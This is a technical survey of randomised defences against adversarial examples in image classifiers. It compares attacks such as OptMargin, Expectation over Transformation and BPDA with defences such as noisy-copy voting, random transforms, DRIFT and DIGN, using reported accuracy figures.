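Cao and Gong attacked 100 correctly classified images per dataset, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn. They made the adversarial examples using the network alone, then tested them against the vote. In the untargeted results, an attack on an image counted as a success if the vote mislabelled at least one of that image's examples. Without the vote, nearly all of these attacks succeeded, except the targeted fast gradient sign method, which succeeded 38% of the time on MNIST and 72% on CIFAR-10.

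| Attack | MNIST, targeted | MNIST, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 0.2% | 19% | 2.6% | 16% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | 0.1% | 12% | 2.7% | 17% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 19.1% | 95% | 6.3% | 41% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.1% | 18% | 29% | 85% |
| Fast gradient sign | 11% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| Saliency map (changes few pixels, by a lot) | 53% | 98% | 78% | 100% |

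The vote did best against attacks that stop nearest the boundary. The fast gradient sign method usually overshoots it, and on CIFAR-10 its untargeted version succeeded on every image. Cao and Gong suggest that examples with more distortion tend to be further past the boundary, which fits these results.

The vote was still wrong in some cases where it appeared to defeat the attack. On MNIST, it returned the attacker's target label for 0.2% of the 900 targeted L2 attempts, which is two examples, yet 19 of the 100 images had an example that it misclassified. For most of those 19, the vote must have returned a label that was neither the correct one nor the target.

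An attacker could also defeat the vote with an existing attack by raising $\kappa$, the lead that Carlini and Wagner's attack requires. With $\kappa$ at about 20, the targeted L2 attack succeeded every time on MNIST, with 70% more distortion than at $\kappa=0$. On CIFAR-10, succeeding every time required twice the distortion. The untargeted attack needed a smaller increase in distortion when the attacker tried several values of $\kappa$ on each image and kept the smallest perturbation that fooled the vote. It then succeeded on all 100 images in both datasets, and the average L2 distortion rose by 17% on MNIST, from 1.35 to 1.58, and by 73% on CIFAR-10, from 0.11 to 0.19.

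Cao and Gong object that some of the digits made at $\kappa=20$, such as a 4 that the attack turned into a 0, no longer look like the original and so shouldn't count as adversarial examples. This objection is fair for the targeted attack on MNIST but weak for CIFAR-10, where an L2 distortion of 0.19 amounts to less than one step per pixel value on the 0–255 scale.

### Stretching the perturbation

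Cao and Gong also adapted the attack to their own defence. They took a finished adversarial example with perturbation $\delta$ and moved it further in the same direction,

$$x''=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(x+(1+\alpha)\,\delta\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of extra distortion and the clipping keeps pixel values valid.

| Dataset | Best version of the attack | Extra distortion for 50% success | Highest success rate | Extra distortion at the highest rate |
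|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L2 | 25% | 64% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 75% | 85% | 180% |

Success rises with $\alpha$ and then falls, because a long enough straight push carries the example through the target class and out the other side. This matters only for targeted attacks, since an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The stretched attack also never recalculates its direction, although the shortest route to the boundary may not be the best route to a point well beyond it. It is therefore a weak adaptive attack, weaker than raising $\kappa$, and its failures provide little evidence of how well the vote would hold up against an attacker who optimised against the noise.

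*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) later tested the vote on MNIST with an attack that sees only the final label. With 2,000 queries per image, the attack succeeded against the vote 82% of the time within an L-infinity distortion of 0.3 and 93% of the time within an L2 distortion of 3.0. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as a white-box attack designed for randomised defences. The vote slowed the attack slightly, because random label changes near the boundary made the boundary harder to locate. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) traces a more successful line of work back to Cao and Gong. That work kept the vote but proved how much distortion it can withstand.

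### How OptMargin works

OptMargin puts the noisy copies into the attack's objective. The attacker picks 20 offsets $v_1,\dots,v_{20}$ and looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the network wrong at all 20 shifted points:

$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+c\sum_{i=1}^{20} g(x'+v_i).$$

Here $g$ is the same margin loss as in Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack. The last offset is zero, so the altered image must itself get a wrong label. The other 19 offsets have the same length and point in random directions perpendicular to one another. *Feedback Learning for Improving the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) calls OptMargin an "orthogonal-direction ensemble attack".

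OptMargin draws the offsets once and keeps them fixed, which makes the optimisation more stable. Its search can't end on a single lucky draw, as the search in Liu and colleagues' attack could, because all 20 terms have to reach zero at the same time.

On MNIST, He and colleagues set the offsets to a root mean square of 0.3. Cao and Gong's $r$ is also 0.3, but it is the most that any one pixel value can move, so the defender's noise has a root mean square of $0.3/\sqrt3$, or 0.17. On CIFAR-10, the offsets are 8 on the 0–255 scale and the defender's noise averages 2.9. The attacker therefore prepares for displacements 1.7 times as long as the defender's on MNIST and 2.7 times as long on CIFAR-10.

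### Why twenty points are enough

The defender in these tests classified 100 noisy copies, while the attacker optimised over only 20 points. He et al. say they chose perpendicular offsets so that random noise would probably land in the region between them. This can't be literally true in MNIST's 784 dimensions. The 19 offset directions account for only 2.4% of the squared length of a typical noise draw on MNIST, and 0.6% on CIFAR-10, so almost all of the noise lies in directions the offsets don't cover.

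Sampling is a better explanation. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so the 19 offsets are effectively 19 draws of noise with greater length. An example that survives all of them will probably survive new draws too, much as a network that fits its training images tends to do well on new images of the same kind.

If the boundary is flat and the offsets have root mean square $\varepsilon$, the part of each offset towards the boundary behaves like a normal draw with standard deviation $\varepsilon$. The adversarial example has to be deep enough to withstand the largest of 19 such draws, which averages $1.84\varepsilon$. On MNIST this depth is 0.55, or 3.2 times the standard deviation of the defender's noise, and 99.9% of noisy copies would keep a wrong label. The chance of drawing offsets that leave fewer than 90% of copies with a wrong label is below 1%, and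 the attacker needs little more than half to win the vote.

More noisy copies wouldn't have rescued the defender, since the most common label in the cube around an OptMargin example is wrong.

The extra length of the offsets also protects against curvature. A bulging boundary falls away in proportion to the square of the sideways distance, so at the offsets it has fallen away three times as far as at a typical noisy copy on MNIST, and seven times as far on CIFAR-10. An example that is still in the wrong class at the offsets therefore has some margin at the shorter distances the defender samples.

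### Accuracy under OptMargin

He and colleagues tested the vote on 100 images from each dataset, with Cao and Gong's values of $r$. The distortions below are root-mean-square values, on a scale of 0 to 1 for MNIST and 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10.

| Images | MNIST distortion | MNIST accuracy under the vote | CIFAR-10 distortion | CIFAR-10 accuracy under the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 99% | 0 | 93% |
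| Carlini and Wagner, $\kappa=0$ | 0.073 | 95% | 0.82 | 71% |
| OptMargin | 0.158 | 1% | 1.13 | 5% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.219 | 16% | 8.00 | 16% |

With only 100 images, the true accuracy against OptMargin could be as high as 5% on MNIST or 11% on CIFAR-10, but chance can't explain the drops from 95% and 71%. People can see the changes on MNIST, though the original digit is still clear. The fast gradient sign results confirm what Cao and Gong had found with untargeted attacks. The network alone got 9% of the fast gradient sign images right on MNIST and 17% on CIFAR-10, so the vote barely helped against a one-step attack that isn't designed to survive noise.

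The extra distortion gives a rough idea of how the boundary curves. On CIFAR-10, OptMargin's examples are 17 further from the original in L2 than the minimal ones, on the 0–255 scale. A flat boundary would require 14.7, so curvature can explain only a little of the extra distance. On MNIST, the extra L2 distortion is 2.4, more than four times the 0.55 that a flat boundary would require. A bulge in the boundary with a radius of about 19 would explain the difference, although limits on pixel values and other nearby classes could account for part of it.

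It is less clear whether OptMargin needs less distortion than the older attack. In tests by He and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner's attack at $\kappa=40$ needed more distortion than OptMargin on both datasets (0.214 on MNIST and 2.86 on CIFAR-10). But $\kappa=40$ is much higher than needed to fool the vote, and they acknowledge that intermediate values would reduce the distortion. When Cao and Gong chose $\kappa$ separately for each image, distortion rose by 17% on MNIST, whereas OptMargin more than doubled it. On CIFAR-10, choosing $\kappa$ this way raised distortion by 73%, compared with 37% for OptMargin. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the two groups used different networks and Cao and Gong's attacker could check each example against the vote before settling on one. OptMargin could probably succeed with less distortion on MNIST if its offsets were closer in length to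 the actual noise.

He and colleagues also combined the vote with adversarial training, but OptMargin still reduced accuracy to 10% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. OptMargin has no limit on distortion, so the distortion it needed is more informative than these accuracies. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone raised the distortion of the minimal attack from 0.82 to 3.83, and fooling the vote as well required only 4.08. On MNIST, adversarial training alone raised it from 0.073 to just 0.088, whereas OptMargin needed 0.158 to fool the vote on the ordinary network. Adversarial training on MNIST used L-infinity attacks, which may be why it helped so little by this measure.

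A smaller experiment used 450 ImageNet photographs and a cube with $r=0.02$. The network classified 65% of the clean images correctly without the vote and 66% with it. Under Carlini and Wagner's minimal attack, the vote raised accuracy from zero to 64%, close to its accuracy on clean images. Under OptMargin, the vote restored accuracy to only 16%. OptMargin's root mean square distortion was just 0.26 on the 0–255 scale, compared with 0.13 for the minimal attack. He et al. call these results preliminary and don't explain why more images recovered than on the smaller datasets.

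OptMargin takes up to 4,000 optimisation steps per image, with 20 evaluations of the network at each step. The slowest case took about eight minutes per image on one graphics card. He and colleagues point out that the attack is 20 times slower than its single-point version, while the vote makes the defender's classifier 100 times slower. The attacker still does far more computation per image, but only has to do it once.

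### Distances in a thousand directions

OptMargin moves the boundary out of the defender's cube, but beyond the cube, the surroundings of its examples still differ from those of clean images. He et al. used this difference to build a detector. From each input, they moved in a straight line in a random direction until the predicted label changed, then recorded the distance and the new label. They repeated this in 1,000 perpendicular directions on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, they covered all 784 dimensions in both directions, for a total of 1,568 searches.

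The boundary was close to minimal adversarial examples in nearly every direction, and most directions led to the original class, which is why the vote corrects them. The boundary was further from OptMargin examples, at a median distance greater than the length of the vote's noise, but usually still closer than it was to clean images. On MNIST, fewer directions led from OptMargin examples to the original class. No single cut-off for the minimum or median distance separated OptMargin examples from clean images on MNIST, so He and colleagues trained a small neural network on the full sorted list of distances and the shares of directions that led to the one, two and three most common neighbouring classes.

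| Classifier under attack | Attack used to train the detector | Clean images flagged | Minimal examples missed | OptMargin examples missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | Minimal | 1.0% | 1.0% | 74.1% |
| MNIST, ordinary | OptMargin | 9.6% | 0.6% | 7.2% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | Minimal | 2.6% | 2.0% | 39.8% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | OptMargin | 10.3% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
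| CIFAR-10, ordinary | Minimal | 5.3% | 3.2% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | OptMargin | 8.4% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | Minimal | 0.0% | 2.4% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | OptMargin | 3.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

A detector trained on OptMargin examples catches most of them, and most minimal examples as well. The MNIST test sets had 2,000 pairs of clean and adversarial images, but for CIFAR-10 He and colleagues set aside only 100 pairs and dropped any in which the clean image was misclassified or the attack failed. The percentages for the adversarially trained network are consistent with 83 remaining pairs, so the miss rate of 1.2% corresponds to one image.

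He and colleagues report an accuracy of 90.4% for the detector on MNIST. This is its worst case across all mixes of clean and adversarial inputs, for the best choice of network and training attack. They compare it with the vote's accuracy on OptMargin examples, but the vote has to find the correct class, while the detector only has to flag the input, and somebody then has to decide what to do with it. Most of the detector's alarms would also be false in ordinary use. If one MNIST image in a hundred were adversarial, a detector with these error rates would flag about ten clean images for every adversarial one.

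The detector is also slow. Searching 1,000 directions took about 70 seconds for a clean CIFAR-10 image on the slowest network. Minimal adversarial examples took much less time because each search ends when it meets the boundary. Searching fewer directions would be faster, and He and colleagues expect the detector to work well if the sample still captures the spread of distances and classes.

A defender would probably have to train a new detector for each network. Paiton and colleagues counted the classes on the other side of the boundary in the 50 closest perpendicular directions around clean CIFAR-10 images. After adversarial training, the mix of neighbouring classes became more even for every class except birds and ships. They searched the closest directions rather than random ones, but their result suggests that what counts as a normal neighbourhood depends on how the network was trained.

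He and colleagues didn't attack the detector, and they left open whether an attacker could create examples whose surroundings look more like those of clean images. Their results give some reason to think so. Detectors trained only on minimal examples missed 40–74% of OptMargin examples, even though OptMargin was designed to defeat the vote, not a detector. On ImageNet, a detector trained on fast gradient sign examples still missed 41% of that type and flagged 39% of clean images, which is not much better than guessing. The fast gradient sign examples had 30 times the distortion of OptMargin's and were much more robust to random noise. An attacker who can use more distortion could start by giving OptMargin longer offsets, so that the boundary is further away in most directions.

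## Averaging the attack over the defence's random draws

OptMargin draws its 20 offsets once and keeps them. An attacker can instead make new random draws at every step and follow their average gradient. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method as Expectation over Transformation (EOT). It works against any random defence the attacker can simulate, including random crops, rotations and chains of image filters. By 2022, EOT and its refinements had broken most defences that preprocess images at random, although plain PGD with a single draw per step would also have broken many of them. Two newer defences, DRIFT and DIGN, have high reported accuracy under averaged attacks, but the attacks were probably too weak to show how robust the defences are.

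### One step of the averaged attack

Write $h_\theta(x)$ for the input after random preprocessing with settings $\theta$, such as a crop position or a sample of noise. At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. Draw $m$ settings $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ from the distribution that the defence uses.
2. Pass the current image through the defence with each setting and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
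3. Average the $m$ gradients.
4. Take one step along the average and return to the distortion limit.
5. Discard the settings and draw new ones.

Combined with PGD, the step becomes

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\left\{x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\nabla_x L\big(h_{\theta_j}(x^t),y\big)\right)\right\}.$$

The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so these steps increase the average loss over the defence's randomness. If $V$ is the variance of a single gradient, the average of $m$ gradients has a mean squared error of $V/m$. This error doesn't depend on the number of possible settings, so a defence with billions of settings is no harder to average over than one with a few hundred, unless its gradients vary more.

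Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues wanted to fool an image classifier through a camera rather than break a defence. Ordinary adversarial examples often stop working when the viewing angle or lighting changes. The researchers made targeted examples from 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tested each under 1,000 new combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness and Gaussian noise. On average, the classifier gave the target label to 96.4% of the transformed copies and the correct label to 0.9%. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised surface pattern, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. A wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation.

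Liu and colleagues' region-based attack is roughly EOT with $m=1$ and an early stopping rule. OptMargin uses fixed offsets, so it may produce an example that works only for those offsets, whereas EOT measures the loss at new settings in every step. To save rendering time, the 3D version of EOT only partly refreshed its settings, reusing up to 80% of its 40 views from one step to the next.

### Preprocessing without a usable gradient

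Some preprocessing steps have no useful gradient to average. JPEG compression rounds numbers, for example, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the compressed image the same, and the gradient is zero. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, dealt with this by using Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, then replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when working backwards to the gradient. If the preprocessing $g$ barely changes the image, the attacker can simply treat it as having no effect:

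$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

For a preprocessing step that changes the image more, the attacker can train a small network to approximate it. The forward pass still has to use the real defence. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, because each of its gradients is slightly wrong. If the preprocessing is also random, the attacker averages the approximate gradients over several draws.

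### Resizing, padding and cropping

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, 2017) resized each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then placed it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. Combined with adversarial training, the defence came second out of 107 teams in a 2017 competition.

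Xie and colleagues tested the defence on 5,000 ImageNet pictures that all their networks classified correctly. In a grey-box test on the Inception-v3 network, Carlini and Wagner's attack cut accuracy to 0% without the defence, but only to 96.9% with it. A one-step attack, which tends to go further past the decision boundary, cut the defended network's accuracy to 52.4% when it could change each pixel value by up to 10 on the 0–255 scale. In the strongest test, the attacker knew about the defence and optimised against a fixed set of patterns, which cut accuracy to 32.8%. They didn't try optimising over all 12,528 patterns, which they called "computationally impossible".

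An attacker doesn't need to try every pattern. Athalye and colleagues used fresh patterns at every step and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0% within an L-infinity limit of 0.031. Their targeted attack also succeeded on every image, even though they counted a success only if the classifier was wrong in all ten draws. They concluded that the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns.

Guo, Rana and colleagues had proposed five kinds of preprocessing for ImageNet:

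- random cropping and rescaling
- reducing the number of colour levels
- JPEG compression
- dropping random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly
- rebuilding the picture from small patches of clean images

The best of these kept accuracy above 60% under their designers' strongest attack, and the designers considered it crucial that an attacker couldn't know the random choices in advance. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT against cropping, BPDA against colour reduction and JPEG, and both together against the last two. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defence, and every targeted attack succeeded. The amount of distortion this took is less clear, since the root mean square is 0.05 in their text but 0.005 in their summary table.

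### The Barrage of Random Transforms

In 2019, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues combined many weak transformations into the Barrage of Random Transforms. For each image, the defence randomly chooses several transformations, their order and their strength. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes ten groups of transformations, including swirling, zooming, added noise and colour changes. Raff and colleagues tested the defence against EOT combined with BPDA and reported robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defences.

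The Barrage's code was not public, so *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) rebuilt the defence to find out whether the BPDA networks had weakened the attack. The experiments used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255 and 40 steps of PGD with EOT. The table gives accuracy for each way of computing the gradient.

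| Version of the Barrage | No attack | BPDA networks | Treating each transformation as having no effect | Exact gradients wherever they exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 transformations | 88.1% | 52.3% | 36.5% | 25.2% |
| 21 transformations, all differentiable | 87.4% | 65.3% | 41.3% | 26.1% |

The BPDA networks did worse than ignoring the transformations. Each pixel they output depends only on input pixels up to 11 positions away, so they can't imitate a crop that moves parts of a 224 × 224 image much further than that. Sitawarin and colleagues also trained the networks on untransformed images, but during an attack the networks receive images that other transformations have already altered. One bad approximation can then spoil the gradient for the whole chain of transformations.

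They then built a stronger defence from 33 differentiable transformations and tuned it automatically for robustness. Ordinary EOT reduced its accuracy on Imagenette from 89.0% to 70.8%, and a new attack reduced it to 6.3%. The 6.3% figure is for this tuned defence, although it is often associated with the Barrage.

The new attack changed three things. First, it averaged the logits over the draws before computing the loss, and used the difference between the best wrong logit and the correct one:

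$$L=\max_{j\neq y}\bar F_j-\bar F_y,\qquad \bar F=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m f\big(h_{\theta_k}(x)\big).$$

Ordinary EOT averages the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is close to zero for any draw the network still classifies correctly with high confidence. The draws the attacker most needs to change therefore contribute least to the average gradient, which is a likely reason the new loss works better. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the new loss also made the gradients less variable. The attack also gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and it added several kinds of momentum, which carry information from earlier steps into the current one.

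Of the three changes to the old attack, momentum mattered most. Adding it alone brought accuracy down to 23%, while the other two together brought it down to 51%. The full attack still needed more than 1,000 steps before its progress slowed, so a 40-step test would have made the defence look much better than it was.

On CIFAR-10 the random transformations did somewhat better. The new attack left accuracy at 29.9%, compared with 33.8% for ordinary EOT. Adding adversarial training raised accuracy to 41.3%, but adversarial training without random transformations reached 45.3%. On Imagenette, the combination reached only 8.7%, compared with 37.1% for adversarial training alone. Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 attack steps per training image, and they suspect the resulting examples were too weak for the network to learn from.

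### Whether a more expensive attack counts as protection

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, tested three randomised defences: cropping and rescaling, Cao and Gong's vote over noisy copies, and their own method, which adds random noise to every pixel and then reduces the number of colours or smooths the picture. Against grey-box attackers, the right amount of randomness improved robustness with little loss of accuracy on clean images. White-box attackers using BPDA and EOT defeated all three defences, but more randomness forced them to use more steps or larger perturbations.

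Sharad and colleagues suggest that a randomised classifier may therefore be safe enough where the attacker must work in real time or can make only very small changes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reject the argument about time because, in their view, a defence that raises the attacker's work from one second to ten hasn't become more robust. Both positions are reasonable, but for different situations. The extra time matters when the attacker has to alter a live video stream, but not when they can prepare a sticker or an image in advance.

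In Sharad and colleagues' test, the attacker can submit only one adversarial version of each image. But if a real system makes a new random draw for every submission, an attacker could send the same image repeatedly until one draw fails to stop the attack.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that defences rarely benefit from randomness unless they include it in a principled way.

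### Breaking random defences without averaging

After 2018, researchers commonly assumed that random defences would stop any attack that didn't use EOT. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* by rerunning five successful attacks with one draw per step. They kept the original code and changed only the number of steps and the learning rate, which sets the step size.

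| Defence | Steps × draws with averaging | Success | Steps with one draw each | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' preprocessing | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Randomly switching off neurons | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Keeping only each layer's largest activations | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
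| Detecting attacks with a statistical test | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Against random resizing and padding, the attack without averaging needed 200 gradients instead of 30,000. The reduction varied by defence, and there was none against the statistical test, where both versions used 4,000. Gao and colleagues lowered the learning rate in three of the five cases, by a factor of 2 to 100. In a separate test on images rotated by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way, an attack using 50 gradients fooled the network on every image, whether it took 50 steps with one draw each or 10 steps with five draws each.

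A long attack averages over draws implicitly, because every step uses a different draw and the final perturbation adds up many steps. The parts of the gradient that differ from draw to draw tend to cancel, while the shared part accumulates. The distortion limit restricts this effect, because a pixel that reaches the limit can't move any further. If the noise is so strong that each step moves a pixel up or down almost at random, the pixel takes about $(\varepsilon/\alpha)^2$ steps to cross its allowed range, so its position reflects roughly that many recent draws. With $\varepsilon=8/255$ and a step size of $\alpha=2/255$, this is only 16 draws, and halving the step size would raise it to 64.

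Averaging helped when the noise was strong. Gao and colleagues ran targeted attacks on networks trained on noisy images, which classified each ImageNet picture by majority vote over copies with Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.5$. Each attack used 1,000 gradients and an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images when it took 100 steps and averaged ten draws at each, and on 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one draw at each. With 1,000 test images, the gap is probably not due to chance. They compared several step sizes and used the best result for each attack, but a longer run with smaller steps might have closed part of the gap.

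Gao and colleagues argue that defenders who see EOT succeed may wrongly conclude that the defence would have stopped a simpler attack. They don't recommend abandoning EOT. The draws within a step can also run in parallel, while the steps must run one after another, so averaging may save time even when it doesn't save computation.

### DRIFT: filters with conflicting gradients

Averaging works best when the gradients from different draws point in similar directions. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) is designed to prevent this. It places four small filters in front of an existing ImageNet classifier and uses one at random for each prediction. Training rewards correct labels on clean and attacked images and penalises pairs of filters whose gradients align.

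With DRIFT, a ResNet-v2 classifier reportedly reached 84.7% accuracy on clean images and 53.8% under PGD with EOT at a limit of 4/255. In the same comparison, adversarial training reached 16.3% and DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a generative model, reached 36.4%. DRIFT also adds less than a millisecond per image. Most of its robustness came from the penalty on similar gradients, since the filters scored only 3.7% without it.

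Guesmi and Shafique offer a proof that conflicting gradients limit how well a perturbation made for one filter works on the others, but an averaging attacker uses all four filters. Suppose the four filters' gradients are perpendicular and equally long. Moving along their average then raises the loss on each filter half as fast as attacking that filter alone. To a first approximation, the attacker needs twice the L2 distortion for the same increase in loss, which is a real but limited obstacle.

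Guesmi and Shafique used 40 steps with five draws each in their main tests and mention no restarts. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives 10 to 30 draws as typical. Guesmi and Shafique's appendix shows how much this matters for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

| L-infinity limit | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

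At 4/255, robust accuracy falls by a third between five draws and 20, and it is still falling at 20. Random sampling is also a poor way to attack a defence with only four settings. An attacker who runs each filter once gets the exact average from four gradients, while five random draws miss at least one filter 77% of the time. Guesmi and Shafique don't report the four-gradient attack. It would need less computation than their main attack and would probably push accuracy below the figures for 20 draws.

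They also highlight 60.2% for ResNet-v2 under EOT with BPDA. The filters are differentiable, so BPDA only replaces exact gradients with worse ones. The lower figure of 53.8%, obtained with exact gradients, is more relevant.

Guesmi and Shafique checked for hidden gradients by comparing computed slopes with measured changes in the loss along random directions. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they considered small. But the median gradient length was 1.67, and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the slope in a random direction is typically about $1.67/\sqrt{150528}=0.004$. The mismatch was at least as large as the typical slope, so the check can't show that the gradients were right.

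Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed five warning signs of misleading gradients, such as black-box attacks that beat white-box ones. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a random defence can show none of these signs and still appear robust because of misleading gradients.

### DIGN: adapting a robust network to noise

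*DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) starts from an adversarially trained network. It freezes the network, inserts small trainable adapters before the activation functions, and trains only the adapters on attacked images with Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.1$. At prediction time, the defence adds fresh noise, smooths the image 50 times with an edge-preserving filter, and classifies it once.

On CIFAR-10, DIGN's accuracy was 82.3% on clean images and 79.6% under PGD with a limit of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, it was 76.1%, compared with 47.0% for the original network. The tests were more thorough than DRIFT's. Ye and colleagues used 9,000 test images and three training runs, computed exact gradients through the whole defence, and averaged 20 draws per step. PGD took 20 steps from one random start, and each attack in AutoAttack took 100 steps with one restart.

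Training accounts for most of the gain. Adding noise without adapters lowered the original network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.0% to 39.0%. Trained adapters raised it to 70.0%, and the filter raised it further to 76.1%. Training the whole network from scratch on noisy images gave only 46.0%. The adapters also depend on the noise. Removing it at prediction time from the version without the filter cut accuracy to 37.4%, below the original network's. This contrasts with Gao and colleagues' finding that random defences protect less once a network has learned to handle their randomness.

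The gradient measurements suggest that 20 draws may be too few. Ye and colleagues compared gradients from different noise draws on the same image, using the unfiltered version. The gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.43 for the original network with noise and 0.00095 for DIGN. If all the gradients have similar lengths, an average of 20 draws has a cosine of 0.97 with the true average gradient for the original network, but 0.14 for DIGN. An attacker would need about 1,050 draws for the error in DIGN's average to be as small as the true average gradient. The PGD attack used 400 draws per image over all its steps.

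A weak shared gradient could mean either that no small perturbation works against most noise draws, which is what a defender wants, or that such perturbations exist but are hard to find. Accuracy without the filter fell from 74.9% with five draws to 68.7% with 30, so more sampling was still helping the attacker. With the filter, it fell only from 80.5% to 79.7% over the same range. Ye and colleagues interpret this as stability, but if the filtered gradients vary as much as the unfiltered ones, 30 draws would be far too few to reveal a weakness.

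Two of their other attacks suggest that the defence has hidden weaknesses. One turned off the noise while searching and ignored the filter when computing gradients. With 20 steps and one gradient per step, it reduced accuracy to 75.8%, lower than PGD did with 400 exact gradients. Since cruder gradients worked better than exact ones, the exact-gradient attack clearly did not find the best perturbations. Square Attack, a black-box method that uses only the model's scores, reduced accuracy to 75.7%. A black-box attack beating a gradient-based one is one of the five warning signs, although Square Attack also used up to 100,000 predictions per image. Ye and colleagues take the similar results as support for the defence.

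The L2 results are also suspiciously good. An attack with an L2 limit of 0.5 lowered the original network's accuracy from 82.2% to 58.2%, but DIGN's only from 82.3% to 82.2%. AutoAttack's result is limited evidence of robustness, because AutoAttack left Sitawarin and colleagues' defence with 85.5% accuracy on Imagenette, while their own attack lowered it to 6.3%. Their attack would be a good next test for DIGN, with momentum, averaged logits, several restarts and at least 1,000 draws per step. The network is small enough that testing a few hundred images should be feasible.

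## What the randomness itself contributes: two controlled studies

A random defence usually alters the input and hides from the attacker which random draw the defender will use, and it often comes with a retrained network. Two studies tried to isolate the effect of the randomness. Gao and colleagues varied how well the network coped with the defence's noise, and found that most of the apparent protection disappeared once it coped well. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) replaced random noise with fixed noise in three defences. Two lost almost no robustness, but the third, which uses a diffusion model, did lose some. Randomness can help when the best perturbation against one draw fails against the others, provided the attacker can't keep trying.

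### Inputs with a single number

A classifier is invariant to a defence if the defence's noise never changes its answer. With full invariance, the noise has no effect, so it doesn't hinder the attacker. Gao and colleagues analysed classifiers that are less than fully invariant, using a model where each input $x$ is one number. The two classes, $-1$ and $+1$, are equally common, and the inputs of each are normally distributed around the label with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can shift an input by up to $\varepsilon$ towards the other class.

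Without a defence, the best classifier returns the sign of $x$, and under attack it is right on a share $\Phi(1-\varepsilon)$ of all inputs. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$. The mean stands in for the systematic change that many kinds of preprocessing make to an image. Retraining moves the classifier's boundary from 0 to 1, which cancels the mean but leaves the spread, so the share becomes

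$$\Phi\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

A majority vote over many draws then averages out the spread as well, and the defended classifier returns the sign of $x$ again. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the model gives these shares:

| Version | Right without an attack | Right under attack, of all inputs | Right under attack, of those right before it |
|---|---|---|---|
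| No defence | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Noise, original classifier | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Noise, retrained classifier | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Noise, retrained, full vote | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, and they prove that in this setting this measure strictly falls as the classifier becomes more invariant. The share of all inputs instead recovers as the classifier becomes more invariant and the noise loses its influence, but it never exceeds the undefended 0.69. Noise improves the last column because it makes the classifier wrong on many borderline inputs before any attack, and the column excludes those inputs.

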